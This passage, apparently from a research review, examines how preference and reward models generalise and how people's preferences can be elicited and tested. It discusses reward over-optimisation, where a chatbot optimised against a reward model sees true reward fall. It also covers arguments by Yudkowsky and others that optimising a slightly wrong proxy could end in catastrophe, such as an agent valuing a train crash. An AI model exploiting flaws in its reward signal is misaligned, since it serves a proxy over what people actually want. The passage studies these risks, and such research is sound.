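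The models also memorised features of how researchers had built the datasets. Strong predictors of memorisation included which of the 21 chatbots had written an answer in PRISM, and whether a Community Alignment user came from a recruitment wave aimed at people with less education. Neither would help predict new people's choices about a new chatbot's answers. Verhoeven and colleagues note that their analysis finds associations, not causes, and that running five tests per pair makes the estimates noisy. A reduced version of the experiment with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

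New prompts also lower scores, though by less than the headline figures suggest. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which were real users' requests that no earlier test had used. Leading reward models scored about 20 percentage points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. But on the new test, models usually have to pick the best of four answers instead of the better of two. A model that picks the right answer in 95% of pairs would pick it from four answers only 86% of the time if its errors were independent, so the format alone could account for up to nine points of the drop. The new test also covers harder skills, such as following precise instructions, on which even the best model scored 66%.

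### More optimisation with the same data

Chatbots are optimised to score well on reward models, so errors that seldom affect an accuracy test can have a large effect on the chatbot. In 2023 Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this using a large reward model in place of human annotators. As they optimised chatbots against smaller reward models trained on its judgments, the true reward, meaning the large model's score, first rose and then fell, which researchers call over-optimisation.

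Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the best achievable reward depends on the amount of data. They measure the amount of optimisation by K, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is how far the new choice of answers departs from the original chatbot's. Picking the best-scoring of N answers gives K = ln N − (N − 1)/N, or about 8 for the best of 8,192. In their theory, the true rewards of different answers are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons, the average improvement is at most

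σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm in the formula, further optimisation can't raise this limit without more data, and more data raises it very slowly. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by less than 40%.

In their experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters judged up to 300,000 pairs of answers, and models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from its judgments. The best true reward grew with the square root of the logarithm of M, as the theory predicts, and this curve explained 95% to 99% of the variation. For the smallest learner, a plain logarithm fit about equally well.

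The theory assumes that answers outside the data are no worse on average than the original chatbot's, so choosing among them neither helps nor hurts. But choosing can hurt in the phone example, where the phones with no radio score well because they lack something the buyer needs. The experiments used another model's scores in place of human preferences, so they can't show how often real annotators care about something the comparisons don't reveal.

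### Shifts that simple models survive

Not every new condition causes a failure. Prospect theory, for example, generalized to unfamiliar gambles more reliably than flexible models did. According to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), translating prompts into other languages lowered reward-model accuracy only from 72.3% to 70.3% in one experiment. Replacing some words in the answers with random ones lowered it to 65.7%, but this may also have damaged the answers.

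The strongest evidence for general preferences comes from Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*. They trained a language model on 800,000 pairs of answers from the mathematics section of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, using readers' votes as the preferences. The model correctly predicted 62.9% of people's choices between chatbot answers on general subjects, slightly more than an established reward model (60.2%), but it scored lower than that model on RewardBench (83.3% against 89.8%). People who vote on mathematics answers evidently reward some of the same qualities as people who choose between chatbot answers on other subjects.

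Wang and colleagues then scaled up to 15 million training pairs from across the site and models of up to 72 billion parameters. With more data, models of every size got steadily better at spotting answers that looked good but contained errors or missed the question. Larger models also improved on more of the tests with right answers, such as mathematics and coding. But neither more data nor larger models clearly improved results on subjective preferences. Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger models became more neutral about style while some of the human or AI judges in these tests did not. More data of this kind therefore helps a model recognise mistakes, but there is little sign that it helps the model learn tastes the data don't contain.

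Larger models have also done better on unfamiliar examples in other work, up to a point. In *SoliReward* (2025), which studies reward models for generated video, going from one billion to eight billion parameters raised accuracy on out-of-distribution data by up to five percentage points, but raised accuracy on familiar data only modestly. A further increase to 14 billion helped little, probably because the training data had become the limit.

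More varied training addresses the problem more directly, by separating attributes that used to occur together. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training examples in which the rewritten answer loses, and the rate of conflict with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. They tested it on 28 kinds of change that shouldn't affect which answer is better, including typos, extra punctuation and misleading comments in computer code. The table compares its accuracy with that of a model trained in the usual way.

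| Type of question | Usual training, original then altered | Paraphrase training, original then altered |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6%, then 78.3% | 90.5%, then 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6%, then 54.1% | 66.4%, then 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6%, then 75.3% | 78.9%, then 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6%, then 65.9% | 84.9%, then 69.1% |

The drop shrank in all four categories, even though paraphrasing was only one of the 28 changes. But accuracy on the original questions fell, and on safety the new model did worse than the usual one even after the changes. Varied training also can't reveal a preference for an attribute that nobody thought to vary.

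### Whether human value is complex and fragile

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, made the best-known argument that such gaps could be catastrophic. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), someone asks a wish-granting device to get their mother out of a burning building, and specifies only that she end up far from its centre. The building explodes and throws her body clear. The wish did not require her to survive, and adding that requirement would still leave out her health, her memories and much else. Yudkowsky concludes that what people want has no short description.

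*Value is Fragile* (Yudkowsky, 2009) adds that a mostly correct description of human values may not be enough. It claims that a future without detailed inheritance from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth". For example, a civilisation that shared every human value except the dislike of repetition might find its single best experience and replay it forever.

The claim that human values are complex is separate from the claim that they are fragile, and the results above bear mainly on fragility. The phone buyer's preferences consist of only two weights and one requirement, yet leaving out the requirement ruins every design. Complex values can be robust. Suppose a thousand attributes each add between 0 and 0.1% of the maximum possible utility, whatever the others are. An optimiser that ignores one of them and is right about the rest loses at most 0.1% of that maximum. Evidence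 that people choose by a few attributes is therefore no evidence that an approximate model of their values is safe to optimise.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem supports fragility when an omitted attribute shares resources with the others and its minimum possible value is very low. Human survival and health seem to meet these conditions, but some things people value could disappear without ruining everything else. The theorem also assumes that a machine optimizes a fixed proxy as far as possible.

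Cross and colleagues proved that a tiny error rate can allow a catastrophe. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches, which gives four possible states. It agrees with people about three of them but gives the highest value to the fourth, a train crash. With 20 switches there are about a million states, and a single error could be enough to allow a catastrophe. But if people consider a tenth of the states perfect, an agent would have to be wrong about more than a tenth of the states before every kind of optimiser was certain to end in the worst one.

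These proofs show that catastrophic proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues stress that they don't show how likely training is to produce one. In their proof for continuous worlds, the value function has a thin spike at the worst possible state, which a learner that favours simple rules may be unlikely to acquire. An additive model with a few part-worths can't contain an isolated spike, but it can easily leave out an attribute. Aouad and colleagues mention a stronger result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), in which an agent that optimises over a large space of outcomes ends in catastrophe with high probability. That probability depends on the model's assumptions about how the agent's objective differs from what people want.

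*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that nobody would expect a system to disempower humanity just because it values green tea slightly too much, even though that system is misaligned. A small error alone isn't enough to cause such a disaster. The size of the loss also depends on what the error concerns, how scarce the shared resources are and how hard the system optimises. Overvaluing green tea is harmless in a system that plans a menu, but it could be serious in one that allocates all the world's farmland.

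The reward-model tests show that today's learners miss exceptions and confuse correlated attributes, so the kind of error the argument requires is common. The tests don't measure how much each error matters, and most of the errors they found concern length, format and tone. Yudkowsky has also added a note to the 2007 essay saying that its point was how much a system's goals would have to include, not that AI systems would fail to understand or predict human values. A language model might correctly predict that the buyer needs a phone that works on her network, while the reward model used to train it gives the radio no weight.

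## Methods that use simple structure without relying on it

In the example of the phone without a network, the model was wrong about roughly six of 300 comparisons. In each of these, only one phone had the radio for the buyer's network, and she picked that phone. A learner that checks its errors for such patterns can start with a simple model and still detect that the model is too simple.

### Starting with few attributes

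A sparse prior is a starting belief that most attributes don't matter. If a learner records 50 attributes of each phone and expects about four to matter, the initial odds against any one attribute mattering are 46 to 4, or 11.5 to 1.

Suppose also that the buyer gives her usual answer 95% of the time. A model that includes the radio gives each of the six disputed choices a probability of 0.95, and a model that ignores it gives each a probability of 0.05, 19 times lower. Together the six choices favour including the radio by 19⁶, or about 47 million to one. After dividing by 11.5, the odds are still about 4 million to one that the radio matters. With a single disputed choice, they would be only 1.7 to 1, so one slip does little to complicate the model.

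This works only if the prior leaves each attribute some chance of mattering. If the learner assumes that at most five attributes matter, no amount of evidence will add a sixth. The data also can't show that an attribute matters if nobody recorded it or if all the phones share it. And the gain from assuming simplicity may be modest. In the GPS experiment, methods that favoured short rules predicted only slightly better than the best additive model.

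### Choosing the next question

Many random questions give a learner little new information. Adaptive questioning keeps track of which rules fit the answers so far and picks a question that divides them as evenly as possible. One yes/no answer can at best halve the number of remaining rules. In the chatbot example, 34 perfectly chosen questions could single out one of the 1.5 × 10¹⁰ four-feature rules, whereas 265 random examples were enough for 90% accuracy.

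In *Active Machine Learning for Consideration Heuristics*, Dzyabura and Hauser (2011) applied this idea to screening rules. Their simulated products had four features with four levels each. A buyer could find each of the 16 levels acceptable or not, which makes 65,536 possible rules. Each simulated buyer first described one product they would consider, which revealed four acceptable levels. The learner then showed the buyer one product at a time, and the buyer said whether they would consider it.

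When buyers made no mistakes, the learner found the exact rule after about 13 questions, one more than the theoretical minimum. It removed 76% of its uncertainty with nine questions, while random questioning took 40 to do the same. But when buyers wrongly rejected 5% of acceptable products and sometimes accepted unacceptable ones, 13 questions removed only 56% of the uncertainty.

Dzyabura and Hauser then tested the method on 872 people in a car maker's survey that covered 53 feature levels. Each person judged 29 cars. The learner chose about half of these cars adaptively and drew the rest at random in proportion to market share. The table shows how well each half predicted people's answers about 29 more cars, on a scale where perfect prediction scores 0 and random guessing scores 0.56.

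| Questions used to fit the model | Error of the screening model | Error of the additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.475 | 0.537 |
| Random | 0.512 | 0.512 |

The adaptive questions made the screening model more accurate and the additive model less accurate. This is probably because the learner assumed that people screen when it chose the questions, so the questions revealed less about trade-offs. A learner that starts with the wrong kind of rule may therefore collect data poorly suited to correcting it.

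Mixing in random questions is a sensible safeguard because they cover products the algorithm would not have picked. They also test the learner's accuracy more fairly. The learner can't predict the answers to good adaptive questions, so its accuracy on them is a poor guide to its accuracy on other questions.

Adaptive methods can also allow for mistakes in people's answers. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) describes one method that keeps its questions informative even if a limited number of past answers are inconsistent, and another that gives each possible utility function a probability instead of ruling any out.

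Deciding when to stop asking is harder. Comparing 15 options in every possible pair takes 105 questions. In simulations, *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) found that stopping early can avoid many of these questions if the learner's working model is reasonably calibrated. Its confidence has to roughly match how often it is right, because an overconfident learner will stop too soon.

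A learner can also ask about preferences that earlier data left uncertain. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot starts with no assumptions about how people value the features that earlier data didn't settle, and fairly confident estimates for the others. The most informative comparisons are then between movements that differ on the unsettled features. The method assumes that people pay attention to the features the robot is asking about, so it may misinterpret answers from someone who is focusing on other features.

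### A hundred attributes, seven at a time

Showing someone all the attributes of a product is impractical if there are a hundred of them. Liao, Lall and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *High-dimensional Regret Minimization*, combine adaptive questions with the assumption that at most five attributes matter. Regret here is the share of utility someone loses by choosing from the recommended options instead of the whole catalogue. Their method has three steps:

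1. Divide the 100 attributes into 15 groups of up to seven. For each group, show two real products described only by those attributes. The user picks one or answers that none of these attributes matters, in which case the method drops the whole group. If three attributes matter, at most 21 are left.
2. Test smaller and smaller groups of the remaining attributes until each one that matters stands alone. With 21 attributes left, this takes at most 17 questions.
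3. Ask the user to choose between products that differ on the attributes that matter, until only one product can be the favourite.

In simulations with 100,000 products, the method found the user's favourite after 29 questions on average when two attributes mattered, and after 42 when five did. An earlier method that doesn't assume sparsity needed about 1,100 questions. Users can also stop after 15 questions and receive 30 recommendations, the best of which had less than 4.5% regret on average.

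These simulated users never made a mistake. A single wrong answer of "none of these matters" permanently removes up to seven attributes. If users made this mistake 5% of the time and three important attributes were in different groups, the first step would lose at least one of them 14% of the time. The radio would be especially easy to lose, because a buyer who sees two phones that both have it may well answer that nothing shown matters. The method also stops searching once it has found five attributes, so it would miss a sixth.

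The limit of five comes partly from a survey of 30 people, mostly university students. More than 80% of them said they considered at most five attributes when comparing cars, houses or basketball players, although the lists had between 33 and 104 attributes. The same people then tried the method on cars with 57 attributes. They saw about 15 questions on average and skipped half. Eighteen preferred the method's recommendations to those of a method that makes people select their attributes in advance, eight preferred the other method's, and four found them comparable. None of the five who stopped before the first question were among these eighteen. The study doesn't show whether anyone received their favourite car, because nobody searched the full catalogue to find it.

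### Asking for rules and reasons

One open question can sometimes replace dozens of choices. In the mobile phone study by Ding and colleagues, a single e-mail to a friend worked about as well as models fitted to people's answers. A researcher turns the e-mail into a list of required features, excluded features and weaker preferences. Dzyabura and Hauser consider this approach promising because the friend will act on the e-mail, which gives the writer a reason to state their real limits.

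People may not mention what they take for granted. A buyer whose phones have always worked on her network probably won't list a compatible radio as a requirement. A stated limit may also be only a strong preference. The learner can check this by offering an otherwise excellent phone that is just over the limit.

People can also give reasons for individual choices. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two mushrooms was better, which was better on each feature, and which features mattered. Their learner assumes that the features a person doesn't mention made no difference to that choice. It swaps the values of those features between the two mushrooms and adds the new pairs to its data with the same answer. If the mushrooms differ on three unmentioned features, one answer yields eight labeled pairs, including the original.

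In the experiment, 36 people answered 30 questions each. The learner needed fewer comparisons to become accurate when people gave reasons than when they only chose, especially if just one of the six features mattered. Giving reasons didn't take people significantly longer, but with 12 people per group, the experiment could have detected only a large difference. Participants also worked from a scoring rule the researchers gave them, which made the task easier than in real life and left untested whether people know the reasons for their own preferences.

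Treating unmentioned features as irrelevant can create false data. Suppose the buyer with part-worths of 4 for a low price, 3 for long battery life and 2 for a good camera compares a cheap phone with a good camera to an expensive one with long battery life. She picks the cheap one, by 6 to 3, and gives price as her reason. The learner then moves the good camera to the expensive phone and records that she would still pick the cheap one. But she would pick the expensive one, by 5 to 4. This is the only pair of the 28 on which she and a lexicographic buyer disagree, so the false record makes it look as if she never makes trade-offs.

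### Comparing options one criterion at a time

An overall comparison of two options can miss a good compromise between them. In *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021) give the example of an autonomous car with a comfortable driving style and a fast one. Overall, 60% of people prefer the comfortable style, but most people prefer a car that alternates between the two styles to either one alone, because it is acceptable on both comfort and speed.

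To find such compromises, the learner has people compare each pair of options on each criterion separately. The designer sets a standard, such as support from at least 40% of people on both comfort and speed. The learner then searches for the option, or mixture of options, that comes closest to meeting this standard against every other option. This doesn't require combining the criteria into one score.

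Bhatia and colleagues asked 50 people to compare every pair of five driving styles, both overall and on five criteria such as predictability and collision risk. One style won the overall comparison and came first under all nine sets of weights they tried. They then computed two mixtures of the styles from two standards they had fixed in advance, and asked 41 other people to compare the mixtures with the original styles. One mixture beat the overall winner by 66% to 34%, but the other lost to it by 71% to 29%.

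The result therefore depends heavily on the standard, which the designer has to choose. The evidence for the winning mixture is also fairly weak. If people had no preference, a single mixture would do this well about 3% of the time, and at least one of two mixtures would up to 6% of the time.

The method also needs a lot of data because it doesn't assume any similarity between options. It requires 50 separate estimates for five styles and five criteria, and would require 16,290 per criterion for the 181 televisions on Best Buy's website, so it is more practical for choosing among a few finalists.

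### Testing a learned model

One way to start evaluating a learned preference model is to plot its accuracy on new choices against the number of choices it learned from. If the curve levels off, the model may have learned everything that can be learned from these choices, it may be too simple to learn more, or people may be too inconsistent for any model to do better.

Asking people some questions twice helps estimate how accurately any model could predict their answers. In the car survey, people gave the same answer 90.5% of the time when they saw a car again, as expected if they gave their usual answer 95% of the time (0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905). No model could then be more than 95% accurate, and the limit is somewhat lower if some questions are harder than others.

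The evaluator should also train a flexible model on the same choices. The table shows how to interpret the two models' accuracy once both curves have levelled off.

| Simple model | Flexible model | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the limit | Near the limit | A simple rule fits these choices | Test other contexts |
| Well below | Near the limit | The simple model lacks an attribute or interaction | Look for patterns in its errors |
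| Well below | Well below | Something that affects choices isn't in the data | Ask for reasons and record the context |
| Near the limit | Well below | The flexible model has too little data | Collect more choices |

Even the best result, in the first row, can't show that preferences have few dimensions everywhere. Suppose 20 extra attributes matter only in a situation that makes up 1% of the data, such as when a chatbot user is in distress. Learning them might raise accuracy in that situation from 50% to 90%, which would raise overall accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. With 1,000 test pairs, chance typically shifts the measured accuracy by about one point, so the curve would look flat with or without the 20 attributes. If the situation never occurs in the data, learning them wouldn't raise the measured accuracy at all, and collecting more random test pairs wouldn't help, because they come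 from the same situations as the training pairs.

The evaluator should therefore train the model on some contexts and test it on the others. Hauser and colleagues list conditions worth varying, including time pressure, the number of products, how early people are in their decision, how well they know the product category, and whether an advantage on one feature usually comes with a disadvantage on another. People may be less consistent in some contexts, such as when they are in a hurry, so the repeated questions should cover each context separately.

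Within each context, the most useful test pairs are those for which rival models make different predictions. If a buyer uses a lexicographic rule on a crowded web page and the 4, 3, 2 rule at home, a model that learned only the first rule would still predict 27 of the 28 pairs correctly at home. Asking about the remaining pair a few times would be a more efficient way to find the difference than asking about random pairs, since only about 1 in 28 random questions would test it.

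Next, the evaluator should vary the attributes that the training data held fixed, using pairs of options that differ only in these attributes. Testing the attributes in groups, as Liao and colleagues do, keeps the number of questions manageable, since fifty attributes make only eight groups of up to seven. If changing a group affects people's choices, the evaluator can test its attributes individually.

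Finally, the evaluator should show people the options that the model ranks highest, because an optimiser will pick from these. In the version of the phone example where phones without the radio tend to have better batteries and cameras, the model misranks about 3% of random pairs, so ten random pairs would reveal an error only 26% of the time. But about a quarter of the phones that score at least three standard deviations above average have no radio, so showing the buyer ten of those would reveal the problem about 95% of the time.
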